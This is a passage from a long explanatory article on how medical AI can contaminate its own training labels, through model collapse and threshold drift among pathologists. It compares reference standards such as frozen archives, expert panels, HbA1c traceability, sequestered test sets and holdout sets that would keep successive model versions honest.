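A disease's label can still disappear from the archive. If the training set contained no example of the disease, the classifier will assign a different label to the scan of a patient who has it, and a reader who accepts that label will leave the disease out of the archive again. But the scan remains, so any reader who recognises the disease can restore the label. In a chain of generated reports, by contrast, there may be no patient to re-examine.

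The sampling argument also has very little bearing on common categories. If 31% of polyps are high grade, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some. A lowered threshold might raise the share labelled high grade to 40%, but the archive would still contain plenty of both grades and as varied a set of slides as before. Checking for the usual signs of collapse, such as fewer distinct images or words, would therefore miss the change. A minority label can still vanish within a group of lesions that look alike, as when a model labelled all the borderline polyps low grade.

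*Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* describes a model trained on real scans, with outlines of the cord that an earlier model had drawn and nobody had corrected. The new model underestimated the cord's cross-sectional area on all six types of scan, and its measurements varied more between types than those of a model trained on the original, partly manual outlines. The scans were as varied as before, but the outlined boundary between the cord and surrounding tissue had shifted.

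Other kinds of model keep less real data in the loop:

| Model | What stays real | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | Scans or slides | Rare labels, and minority labels for borderline cases |
| Model that writes reports from scans | Scans | Findings mentioned in the reports |
| Model that writes notes from other notes | Only the human-written notes that developers keep | Rare diseases and the details of individual patients |
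| Image generator | Only the real images that developers keep | Unusual anatomy, rare diseases and groups of patients |

A classifier is therefore protected only while its images are real. When He and colleagues trained an image generator on 5,534 chest X-rays and then on its own output, the share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% by the fourth generation, and signs of pneumonia declined markedly. The researchers also trained classifiers on 5,000 synthetic X-rays and tested them on real ones. Their AUC was 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures than that of classifiers trained on real X-rays. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement.

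*Who's afraid of synthetic data?* extends the warning to virtual histology, which generates images of tissue. It also notes that some carefully designed methods use synthetic data to reduce bias, so generated images are not harmful in every training set. The risk is greater when generated images replace real ones and nobody records which images were generated.

### When the AI writes the report

Models that write reports from scans are closer to true collapse than classifiers are. In He and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the reports became nearly identical even though the images were real. The software searched for the most likely wording of each report, which favours stock phrases. Once most training reports are much the same whatever the X-ray shows, the next model can match them well while making little use of the image.

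Radiologists' corrections can prevent a finding from disappearing from reports completely, but may not prevent a partial loss. Suppose that each generation's archive contains 10,000 new X-rays, 100 of which show a lung nodule. A model trained on complete reports mentions 60 of the nodules in its drafts, and radiologists add half of the 40 it missed, so 80 signed reports mention one. If the next model mentions nodules 60% as often as the reports it was trained on, its drafts will mention 48, and radiologists will bring the total to 74 by again adding half of those missed. The number of signed reports that mention a nodule eventually settles at about 71.

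If radiologists add only a tenth of the missing nodules, the number of signed reports that mention a nodule falls to 64, then 45, and eventually settles at about 22. If they add none, the number falls towards zero, as in He and colleagues' experiment. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what radiologists notice for themselves.

These reports can then become labels for a classifier. If a developer takes a report that doesn't mention a nodule to mean there was none, 29 of the 100 scans with nodules will enter the training set as normal, even with the more careful radiologists. The classifier would learn from real images, but its labels would repeat the omissions of the model that drafted the reports.

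## Which reference standards stay independent of the AI

Labels that have shifted away from patients' true conditions stay that way only if nothing independent of the AI corrects them. Developers could correct them by comparing every new model with a reference standard kept outside the loop. That standard would have to meet four criteria.

1. Influence: nobody who produced the answers was swayed by the AI being trained or judged, or by its predecessors.
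2. Definition: the answers concern the same condition that the AI is meant to detect, under a written definition.
3. Coverage: the cases include current patients and equipment, and enough borderline cases to show where a threshold lies.
4. Reuse: no developer has used the cases to train or tune a model.

Regulators already apply something like the influence test to diagnostic tests in general. Hadd, in *References for independence of training and testing data sets for device validation*, quotes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which says it can be misleading to judge a new test against a procedure that includes the same test. The two will tend to agree too well. A diagnosis by a pathologist who has seen the AI's output is partly such a procedure.

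Only borderline cases can show that a threshold has moved. If only ten of 1,000 polyps have a severity between 50 and 60, a model with a threshold of 50 and one with a threshold of 60 will agree on 99% of the polyps.

### Archives from before the AI

An archive of cases diagnosed before the AI existed is independent of it, unless an older program helped make the diagnoses, as with some electrocardiograms from the 1980s and 1990s. The archive is a weaker standard in how it defines disease and which cases it covers.

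Prostate cancer shows how much grading can change without any AI. Pathologists use the Gleason score, which is higher when the tissue looks more abnormal. Peter Albertsen and colleagues collected the original slides of 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. According to UConn Health Center, where Albertsen worked, someone who did not know the original scores then regraded the slides to contemporary standards. BJU International reports that this second reading, in 2002–2004, raised the score for 55% of the samples, lowered it for 14% and left 31% unchanged. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8.

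A model that agreed perfectly with the later reading would therefore match the original grades in only 31% of cases. A developer who treated the original grades as correct would conclude that the model overgraded more than half the cancers. Albertsen advised rereading old slides "because the yardstick has changed" (*Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Urology Times).

An archive is more useful if it keeps the tissue as well as the grade. The FDA's High Throughput Truthing project is building a set of breast cancer slides for testing models that estimate how densely immune cells fill the tissue around a tumour. Two hospitals cut new sections for the project from biopsies taken between 2015 and 2020, and a third hospital scanned all 122 slides on an FDA-cleared scanner (Garcia, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional cohort for a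 dataset of pathologist annotations*).

That produces a modern image of old tissue, but nobody can repeat a mammogram or CT scan from 2015. The tissue also still comes from patients seen between 2015 and 2020, who may differ from the people who have biopsies today.

Collecting more old cases may not supply enough difficult ones. Most cases in the project's pilot had few immune cells, so Garcia and colleagues ranked the new cases to favour high immune-cell densities, under-represented patients and tissue with unusual features. The ranking makes errors on such cases easier to measure. But the set no longer reflects how common these cases are, so a developer shouldn't choose a threshold by matching the set's share of positive cases.

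### Panels that read without the AI

A panel of experts can grade this year's cases under written rules, with the AI switched off. This avoids relying on past patients and outdated definitions, but panelists disagree with each other. In *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations*, 29 pathologists made 7,373 estimates of immune-cell density. Estimates typically differed by about 4 percentage points where the average estimate was 10% or less, by 14 points where it was 11% to 40%, and by 26 points where it was above 40%.

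A larger panel, like a larger archive, reduces random differences but not a shared shift. If daily work with an AI has moved pathologists' thresholds for calling a polyp high-grade from around 60 to around 55, the panel's average threshold will be close to 55 whatever its size.

Panelists who have used an AI may keep applying its threshold when they grade without it. Medical students kept most of an AI's threshold after it was removed. A hospital could recruit panelists who have never used the AI, while such people are still available. It could also have panelists regrade some slides that they graded before the hospital adopted the AI. If they now give those slides higher grades, their thresholds have moved, although thresholds can also move without AI, as they did with Gleason scores.

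The wording of the question can also shift a panel's threshold. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging AI at Google. A radiology specialist explained that labellers are more sensitive when asked whether a condition can be ruled out than when asked how confident they are that it may be present. In one project, half the labellers interpreted a question differently from the other half, which made at least half the dataset useless. In another, experts' ratings of the same retina image covered all four possible levels of glaucoma risk.

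Labellers may also start to call fewer cases diseased if they see more disease than they would in a clinic, a risk with any set that favours rare or severe cases. To deal with these problems, the teams wrote detailed instructions with example images, tried the instructions out on a few trusted experts, and tested new labellers before they started.

The FDA project took a similar approach after its pilot exposed gaps in the pathologists' training. *Development of Training Materials for Pathologists to Provide Machine Learning Validation Data* describes how an expert panel annotated selected regions and explained the difficulties, creating a reference for training others. The trained pathologists should apply the experts' threshold more consistently. But if an AI had already influenced those few experts, the training would pass that influence on to every pathologist who learned from their annotations.

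The FDA plans to judge an algorithm by comparing how much it differs from pathologists with how much the pathologists differ from each other. This sensibly allows for noise when no single reader is certain to be right, but it can't detect a threshold that the algorithm and all the pathologists share.

### Physical measurements and the HbA1c chain

Some diagnostic questions can be settled by a physical measurement. When a stain for the protein HER2 gives an equivocal result in breast cancer, a laboratory can count copies of the HER2 gene in the tumour's cells. According to Garcia and colleagues, the gene is amplified if there are at least six copies per cell, or at least four copies and at least twice as many HER2 signals as signals from the centre of chromosome 17. An AI's reading of the stain doesn't change the number of copies. Experts chose the cut-offs, but if they revise them, a laboratory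 that has stored the counts can relabel every old case without re-examining the tissue.

However, the count doesn't indicate the tumour's grade. Neither does a stain for basal cells, which helps pathologists decide whether prostate cancer has invaded the surrounding tissue when an ordinary slide leaves them unsure.

An AI can also affect which cases get a physical test. In the English prostate study, one pathologist ordered a stain only after the AI had flagged a suspicious area. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* examines the opposite effect, where AI reduces the need for these stains. That could save time and money, but doubtful cases would then lack a test result that comes from neither the AI nor the appearance of the ordinary slide.

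Laboratory medicine has gone furthest in tying routine results to a physical quantity. One example is HbA1c, haemoglobin with glucose attached, which doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes because it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Manufacturers sell dozens of tests for it. In 1995 the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) set up a working group to make the tests' results comparable, and NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* describes the system the group built.

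The group first defined HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached at a particular end of one or both beta chains. Chemists then purified HbA1c and ordinary haemoglobin and mixed them in known proportions. These mixtures are used to calibrate a reference method, in which an enzyme cuts up the haemoglobin and instruments measure how many of the relevant end pieces carry glucose. Each year a network of laboratories uses this method to assign values to eight pools of whole blood, and manufacturers calibrate their tests against those pools. The laboratories must requalify through two comparisons a year.

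This arrangement is called a traceability chain because anyone can trace a patient's result back through each calibration to the purified molecule. If one manufacturer's machines start to read 5% too high, the next blood pools will expose the error, since the network assigned the pools' values without using those machines. Corrections pass from the reference method down to the hospital, but in the AI feedback loop, the hospital's own results calibrate the next machine.

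Traceability doesn't remove every difference between laboratories. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* describes a European trial in which 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries measured the same two levels of HbA1c. Overall bias was low, but results still varied from one laboratory to another, and some countries and methods did better than others.

A polyp's grade combines several features of its cells and their arrangement, and pathologists set the boundary between low and high grade partly to guide treatment. Nobody can make a reference standard for grade the way a chemist can, by mixing purified substances in known proportions. A computer could measure something exactly, such as the average size of the nuclei, but someone would still have to decide what average size makes a polyp high grade.

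*The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes what laboratories do when they lack a pure substance and a reference method. Different manufacturers may follow an international protocol that makes their results agree, in arbitrary units. Without such a protocol, a manufacturer may use its own arbitrary reference material. Lesion grading is closest to these two cases. Slides graded by an international panel would take the place of the protocol, or a company's own labelled slides would take the place of its reference material. Both approaches can keep results consistent over time, but they can't establish that the line between grades is in the right place.

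When a manufacturer replaces its reference samples, it often uses some of the old ones to transfer the values to the new ones. A hospital replacing its reference slides could easily do something similar by having its panel regrade some of the old slides, mixed in with the new.

### Revised definitions and unnoticed drift

The new HbA1c method measured only the defined molecule, so it gave lower values than the older American scale. NGSP publishes an equation that links the two:

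older scale (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC value (mmol/mol) + 2.152.

An IFCC value of 48 equals 6.5% on the older scale, the usual threshold for diabetes. The change of scale was deliberate, and a laboratory can convert any old result.

Pathologists who revise a grading system have no such equation. If they decide that a certain pattern of glands now counts as high grade, someone has to re-examine the old cases to find the ones that have it. Until then, a training set that spans the revision will contain two definitions of the same grade. The safest course is to keep both grades for each case, with the date and version of the rules for each, so that developers can train on one definition and still see the case's grade under the old one.

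Drift happens without new rules or a specific date of change. Albertsen's second reading took place before an international meeting formally revised Gleason grading in 2005, so that revision can't explain the higher scores. Pathologists had already changed how they used the scale.

A hospital can check whether its pathologists' grading has drifted by mixing old and new slides, hiding their dates and having one panel grade them all under the same rules. Suppose pathologists called 31% of polyps high grade before the AI and 40% after it. If the panel calls 31% of the old polyps and 40% of the new ones high grade, the mix of polyps has changed, perhaps because endoscopists now sample different ones. If it calls 31% of both groups high grade, the polyps are similar and the pathologists have lowered their threshold.

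This comparison works even if the AI has influenced the panel. Panelists with a lowered threshold might call 40% of both groups high grade, but the similarity between the groups would still point to drift in the recorded grades. Such a panel could detect the shift but couldn't determine which threshold is better. All the slides need to be rescanned on the same machine, or the panelists may recognise the older slides.

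Regulators have not yet settled how to handle a changed reference standard in a product that keeps being updated. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the implications of such changes among the gaps in current knowledge.

### Waiting for the outcome

Whether a patient has died doesn't depend on anyone's threshold for calling a lesion high grade. Outcomes also measure what patients care about most, whether the disease will harm them, but they take a long time to observe. *Gleason Score Evolution and the Effect on Prostate Cancer Outcomes* had 16.7 years of follow-up on men who had surgery between 1985 and 1995. If developers retrained a model every two years, it would go through eight generations in that time. Screening programmes can learn from interval cancers sooner, but only about disease that becomes apparent quickly.

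Comparing outcomes within each grade can also be misleading. In the study, regrading the men's tissue under newer guidelines reduced the share with a score of 6 or less from 73% to 29%. Among men with these low scores, the share who died of prostate cancer fell from 5% to 3%, although no man's outcome had changed.

Suppose three low-grade patients have risks of death of 2%, 4% and 12%, and two high-grade patients have risks of 20% and 30%. The averages are 6% and 25%. If the patient with the 12% risk is reclassified as high-grade, the averages drop to 3% and about 21%, so both groups seem to do better. Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. In Albertsen's 1,858 men, mortality adjusted for Gleason score appeared 28% lower with the new scores than with the original ones.

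An AI that lowers the threshold for assigning a high grade would have the same effect, and a hospital could mistake that effect for a benefit of the AI. Counting deaths among patients of all grades together avoids this mistake.

Treatment is harder to account for. Once a polyp is removed, no one can observe what it would have become, and if the AI influenced the decision to remove it, the outcome also depends on the AI. Doctors sometimes monitor lesions instead of treating them, but they tend to choose the ones that look least dangerous, so the results may not show how the treated lesions would have developed.

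Developers can avoid the wait for outcomes by using old tissue from patients whose outcomes are already known. They can run today's model on slides from the 1990s and check whether a different threshold would have separated the men who died of their cancer from those who didn't. The answer would reflect the treatments of the time, some of which have since improved.

### Vaults of human records

*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) proposes building a reference archive as a matter of policy. The title is Shih's term for the decline of medical models that learn repeatedly from unverified AI-generated records. Shih expects such models to write fluently while describing rare diseases as harmless findings, and calls this "interpretative drift". In an imagined example, a model reports the correct measurement for a bright spot on a cancer scan but describes the spot, a growing tumour, as normal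 activity.

The remedy is a Data Purity Standard with two parts. Software would attach a tamper-evident mark to every AI-assisted entry in a patient's record, without extra work for the doctor, so that developers could filter those entries out. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults" of doctor-signed documents, such as final pathology reports and discharge summaries, that had "bypassed generative AI assistance". A committee would audit the vaults and check that they represented different groups of patients.

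Shih, an independent researcher, presents this as theory. Shih reports no experiment and says that nobody has observed the imagined error at scale. The paper relies on the model-collapse experiments by Shumailov and colleagues and by He and colleagues, which support keeping real records in the training set but did not test a vault.

The proposal has a serious gap because a vault excludes only generative AI, and other AI can still influence the diagnoses in it. If a diagnostic classifier leads a pathologist to call a polyp high grade and the pathologist types the report unaided, the report qualifies for the vault even though it reflects the AI's threshold for high grade. Hospitals could close much of this gap by marking every case in which a doctor saw any AI output, but this would miss cases in which a doctor applied a threshold learned from AI in earlier cases.

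A signature shows who took responsibility for a diagnosis but not which criteria they used, so the vault would also need to store the version of the grading rules.

New records would keep entering the vault, so it could cover current patients. But as AI spreads, the AI-free records may come increasingly from certain hospitals, certain doctors or cases that the software couldn't handle. Shih acknowledges that strict filtering would leave less data and that old human records also contain biases.

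The vault fails the reuse test by design, since Shih wants developers to train and correct their models on its records, and the same records can't then be used to test those models fairly. A hospital would have to keep part of the vault from developers for testing. The paper is also inconsistent about how separate the vault as a whole should be. Its abstract calls for physical separation, while the main text calls for logical separation and access controls, which could mean a restricted area on a shared system.

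### Test sets that developers never see

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection of scans founded in 2020 for research on COVID-19, releases about 80% of its data to the public and keeps 20% in a sequestered set that nobody outside can see (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023, *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*). The split is by patient, so a person's later scans always join the earlier ones. Software sorts new patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, age, sex, race and ethnicity, then assigns them at random within each group. This kept the two sets similar in a trial with 5,000 patients, but it worked no better than simple random assignment for the smallest groups, such as the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

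For each test, MIDRC draws a new sample to suit the task and returns only summary results. According to Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, a developer submits a finished algorithm for a stated task and population, MIDRC runs it in an isolated environment, and the results go to the developer and can also go to the FDA. MIDRC (2023) reported that the hidden part of its data contained more than 29,000 imaging studies. MIDRC also ran a public challenge. Over 60 teams registered, nine submitted final code, and MIDRC planned to work with the second-placed entrant on a mock FDA submission.

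Kinahan gives an AUC of 0.82 as an example result. A model's threshold can drift while its AUC stays the same, so a developer worried about the feedback loop would also need the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold hospitals use.

Hiding the test cases keeps developers from seeing them but doesn't change their labels. If hospitals contribute AI-assisted diagnoses, the labels in both the hidden and public sets reflect the AI's threshold. A laboratory test for COVID-19 avoids that problem, but MIDRC sorts patients by whether they ever tested positive, which doesn't establish that the disease was visible on a given scan.

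The FDA's pathology project, by contrast, documents how pathologists made the labels, but it also publishes the labels. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has offered the pilot's data since May 2026 for developing statistical methods, with a warning that the labels vary a great deal. The FDA also intends to share the final validation set. Public labels let everyone compare models on the same cases, but developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident.

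A challenge can test models on a wider range of slides without releasing the slides. *Analysis of computational tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer* describes how researchers used an online platform to test models for the same immune-cell measurement. The later tests used slides from six groups of patients in five European countries. The slides came from clinical trials and ordinary clinics and were digitized on several kinds of scanner.

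Developers can partly check whether a test set has leaked. *ReuScope* (2026) took the 4,385 test files from a 2024 challenge on images from swallowed capsule cameras and compared them with the public data. None was identical to a training file, but one matched a public validation file that had a different label. The test set also contained eight groups of duplicates. A byte-by-byte comparison finds only exact copies, so it would miss a cropped image or another picture of the same patient.

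Even a perfectly hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 100 hidden cases, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 80%. Chance typically moves each score by about four points. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 87% on average, and the developer will naturally keep it. Its advantage comes from luck with those 100 cases, so it will vanish on new patients. With 10,000 cases, the best score would average just under 81%. Versions of one model usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a developer can increase it by repeatedly adjusting the best version and retesting it on the same cases.

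FDA researchers found that test scores became inflated when they retrained several kinds of model and repeatedly tested them on one small hidden set. A method called Thresholdout reduced the inflation. It reports the score from the training data if the score on the hidden set is close to it, and otherwise reports the hidden-set score with random noise added. Each test therefore reveals less about the hidden cases, but the estimate of performance is also less certain.

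Another approach limits the chance of approving a bad update. If each of 20 bad updates has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops approval rules that control this overall chance, and in its experiments they let through more good updates than earlier methods. Developers can also keep test results away from the people who build the model. Innolitics' *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake* quotes FDA guidance that calls for such a "firewall" around both individual-case and subgroup results when a company wants to reuse test data.

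Every new version of a model should also be compared with the original on the same hidden test set of independent answers, to reveal losses that build up across updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon study how a series of approved updates can gradually make a model less accurate, which they call "biocreep". If each version may be up to one point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule.

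No candidate passes all four tests alone. A panel that re-reads a hidden sample of current cases under written rules comes closest, provided someone has checked the panelists' thresholds.

| Candidate | Influence | Definition | Coverage | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive | Passes, unless an older program helped with the diagnoses | Needs re-reading under current rules | Old patients, and old scanners unless tissue survives | Passes only if developers never had access |
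| Panel without AI | Passes if AI has not moved the panelists' thresholds | Passes with written, tested rules | Passes if the sample includes enough borderline cases | Passes for new cases kept hidden |
| Molecular or physical measurement | The result passes, but AI may affect who has the test | Precise, but often answers another question | Only patients who had the test | Depends on who has access |
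| Later outcomes | Fails where AI changed the treatment | Measures harm, not grade | Arrives years late | Depends on who has access |
| Human Vaults (Shih) | Excludes generative AI only | Requires a signature, not a definition | Current, but AI-free cases may be unusual | Fails, because developers would train on it |
| Sequestered set (MIDRC) | Depends on how hospitals made the labels | Depends on the task | New batches arrive, but rare groups stay small | Passes, but wears out with repeated tests |

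## How to update a model without teaching it its own answers

A model left unchanged can become less accurate as patients, equipment and treatments change, but updating it on records it has influenced may teach it its own output. In Adam and colleagues' intensive-care experiment, updating the model worked better than freezing it when the labels were clean, but worse when the model's false alarms had corrupted them.

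Even when labels are clean, retraining on only the newest data is not enough. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on records from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would bring more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar, and the labels came from glucose sensors rather than human judgement. Models retrained on all earlier data, or on a random sample of them, ranked the weeks by risk best. Models retrained only on the latest batch fluctuated more and widened the gaps between groups of patients. The model that was never updated also did worse than the best two, but it wasn't always the worst of the four. If a hospital doubts its newest labels, postponing an update may therefore do less harm than rushing it.

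### Recording the unaided reading first

In a read-first workflow, the pathologist grades the polyp, locks that grade, opens the AI's output and then signs a final grade. The final grade guides the patient's treatment, and the archive keeps both grades. The English hospitals in the prostate study used this workflow in one phase.

If pathologists record a grade before seeing the AI's output, developers can train the next model on that first grade and avoid label contamination. But if the AI then points out a cancer the pathologist missed, the first grade is the worse label. A hospital could send cases where the first and final grades differ to a panel that hasn't seen the AI's output. If pathologists changed 5% of their reports, as in the prostate study, the panel would review about 50 of every 1,000 cases. It should also review some cases where the grades agree, since the pathologist and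 the AI may have made the same mistake.

The first reading isn't fully independent if the pathologist has already learned the AI's threshold, or puts off a difficult decision because the AI's answer is coming. The workflow also doesn't correct for selective verification, because the pathologist's unaided readings cover only patients who had a biopsy, and an imaging AI's output may have largely determined who those patients were. The workflow also doesn't show what would have happened under different treatment, because treatment follows the final diagnosis.

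Having radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's output also takes time. In the MASAI trial, much of the time saved came from using the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram. A hospital could still assign readers this way and hide the score until each radiologist had answered, but a radiologist who knew that a mammogram had two readers could guess that its score was high.

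### Leaving the AI off for a random sample

A hospital can also withhold the AI's output for a random sample of patients. The sample has to be random because cases that lack AI output for other reasons may be unusual, such as slides the software couldn't process. Comparing the sample with the remaining patients shows how much the AI changes diagnoses and how many events it prevents. The CHARTwatch researchers had to estimate the number of prevented events from a survey and patients' charts.

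Suppose doctors call 10% of cases positive without the AI, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 12% with it. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the comparison would detect a real change of that size four times in five, and would report a change in only 5% of comparisons if there were none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of patients needed in each group is about

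n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For proportions of 10% and 12%, the result is 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 patients per group.

The groups don't have to be the same size. If one patient in ten goes without the AI, the hospital needs about 2,000 patients in that group and 18,000 in the other. The study takes longer, but fewer patients miss out on the tool.

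If doctors keep using the AI's threshold when the AI is off, its effect is harder to detect. Suppose half of the two-point rise persists, so that they call 11% of the AI-free cases positive instead of 10%. The hospital would then need about 16,000 patients per group to detect the remaining difference, and would still underestimate the AI's effect by half. It should start the comparison when it introduces the AI, before doctors have learned from it.

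Reading the same cases both ways takes far fewer patients than comparing separate groups, which may by chance contain different numbers of people with obvious disease. In paired readings, an obvious cancer is positive both times and cancels out, so only the cases where the two readings differ matter. The formula is approximately the same, with the share of such cases replacing the part in square brackets. If the AI turns 3% of cases from negative to positive and 1% from positive to negative, the readings differ in 4% of cases and the hospital needs about 780 cases. If the changes are 6% and 4%, it needs about 2,000. The advantage would disappear only if the two readings of a case were unrelated, since they would then differ in 19.6% of cases.

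A read-first workflow automatically produces paired readings, one without the AI and one with it. But these pairs can't replace a random sample when the AI affects treatment, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated.

### How many patients to hold out

A holdout set is a group of patients for whom doctors don't see the model's predictions, so that developers can train the next model on their records. James Liley, who had earlier shown that repeated updating can make risk predictions swing up and down, and his co-workers calculated how large it should be. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost as

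cost(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n).

N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a prediction, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose prediction comes from a model trained on n holdout patients. A larger holdout set improves the next model but leaves more patients without predictions from the current one.

If k₂(n) = c + s/n, where c is the minimum it approaches as n grows and s measures how much a small training set raises it, the cost is lowest when n is about √(sN / (k₁ − c)). A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout set only twice as large, which halves the share of patients held out.

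The paper applies the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers their risk. If developers retrained the score on these women's outcomes, it would underestimate the danger for others like them. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, the best holdout set was about 10,300 women out of 400,000, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size hardly matters. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the set slightly too large rather than too small, because expected harm can rise faster below the best size than above it.

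The held-out women would still receive ordinary care, including aspirin if their doctors thought they needed it, but without the benefit of the score. The paper gives the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another. At those rates, holding out 10,300 women would cause roughly 15 to 35 extra cases over five years. If nobody had the score, there would be about 600 to 1,200 more cases than with the best holdout set. These estimates are rough, partly because the researchers had to estimate from artificial data how the score improves with more training.

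They also prove a general result for a useful score in a population whose risks keep changing. If developers never update the score, or update it on patients it has influenced, the harm from inaccurate predictions grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a holdout set and suitably frequent updates, the harm grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times as large has about 100 times the harm. The proof assumes that harm is proportional to the squared error of the predictions, but they argue that the advantage holds under a somewhat weaker assumption.

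Patients who had a prediction but no treatment can't replace a holdout set. Most will have had low scores, and those with high scores may have gone untreated for a reason, such as their doctor knowing something that wasn't in the model's data.

Doctors may also apply what they have learned from the model to held-out patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors treat only held-out patients, where that is ethical. They are less worried about lasting changes in doctors' behaviour, which they treat as another change in the population. But a lasting change in doctors' diagnostic threshold may be the shift that developers want to keep out of the labels.

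Holdout sets are most useful when predictions change outcomes. They also provide labels free of direct AI influence, but for a polyp's grade, unaided readings of stored slides can provide such labels without denying anyone the tool. Holdout sets only partly solve selective verification. Doctors decide which held-out patients to biopsy without the AI's help, so the records will include some cancers the AI would have missed, but not those the doctors never suspected.

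### Giving AI-assisted labels less weight

Developers can also keep AI-assisted labels but give them less weight in training. Suppose 90% of labels are AI-assisted and readers move 90% of the way towards the AI's threshold. In the earlier threshold formula, a·w is then 0.81, and a push that recurs at every retraining eventually moves the threshold by 5.3 times its own size. If each AI-assisted label gets a tenth of the weight of an AI-free one, the AI-assisted share of the total weight falls from 90% to 47%, and the threshold eventually moves by 1.7 times the push.

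This makes the training set less informative. For estimating an average, 10,000 cases weighted this way give about as much information as 3,300 equally weighted ones. Excluding the AI-assisted labels would leave 1,000 cases.

Weighting also requires the hospital to have recorded which diagnoses were made with AI. If the AI-free cases are unusual, giving them more weight makes the training set less typical of the hospital's patients. A random AI-free sample avoids this problem. Weighting also can't supply results for biopsies that nobody did, or show how treated patients would have fared without treatment.

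### Testing every version on the same cases

A fixed test set with an independent reference standard can reveal a drifting threshold, whatever the cause. Bilionis and colleagues tested each update on both the next batch of patients and a fixed set. The next batch shows how the model would perform in current use, but a change in its score may come from the patients rather than the update. The fixed set removes that uncertainty, though its patients become less typical over time.

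The study also counted flips, cases where the old and new versions give different predictions for the same patient. An update can cause many flips without changing accuracy. If both versions are right on 900 of 1,000 patients but wrong on different ones, 200 patients will get a different answer after the update.

The direction of the changed grades matters most when checking whether an update has moved a model's threshold. If the update changes 40 polyps from low to high grade and 40 from high to low, the old and new models disagree on 80 polyps, but the overall share of high grades is unchanged. If it changes 75 from low to high and five from high to low, the threshold for high grade has probably dropped. Developers can see this without any labels, but they need the reference standard to tell whether the new threshold is better.

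Hatherley and Sparrow point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that if each hospital's copy of a model keeps learning from its own patients, the copies will diverge, and regulators might have to monitor every one. Training all the copies on shared data would keep them the same, but it could make the model worse for some groups of patients and spread one hospital's shifted labels to the others.

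Testing detects a bad update but doesn't repair the training data. It also can't show that a model misses a disease if the test set has no cases of it. If the AI influenced which cases went into the set, the next model's test will leave out the same diseases the AI missed.

### Monitoring a model that changes treatment

Hospitals also need to notice when a model deteriorates between updates. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at the FDA, compared six ways of monitoring for this in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. They simulated an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. The algorithm estimates each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment, and a doctor sees the prediction before deciding whether to book one.

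The researchers used three criteria to evaluate the algorithm's predictions. The first checks how often its high-risk and low-risk predictions come true on average, and the second checks this within particular groups of patients. The third checks whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The researchers tried each criterion on ordinary records, where doctors chose which patients had a follow-up appointment, and on data where chance partly decided which patients had one.

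All six methods keep a running total of errors and raise an alarm when it passes a limit. Suppose that, under the third criterion, the algorithm predicts an 80% risk of readmission for some patients, given the care they actually received. Each patient who isn't readmitted adds 0.8 to the total, and each one who is readmitted subtracts 0.2. If 80% are readmitted, the additions and subtractions balance. If only 70% are, the total rises by 0.1 per patient on average, or by 10 after 100 patients. The real method also includes a small tolerance.

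In the simulations, patients' risk of readmission suddenly rose after the first 500 patients. Among the methods that allowed for the algorithm's influence on treatment, the third criterion was consistently the best at detecting this. Randomisation helped only when the risk rose for patients with a follow-up appointment. When it rose for those without one, detection was faster with ordinary records, because they contained more such patients. A method that ignored the algorithm's influence was the fastest when risk rose for everyone, but among the slowest in other simulations. It was fastest in that case partly because the algorithm's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors started using it.

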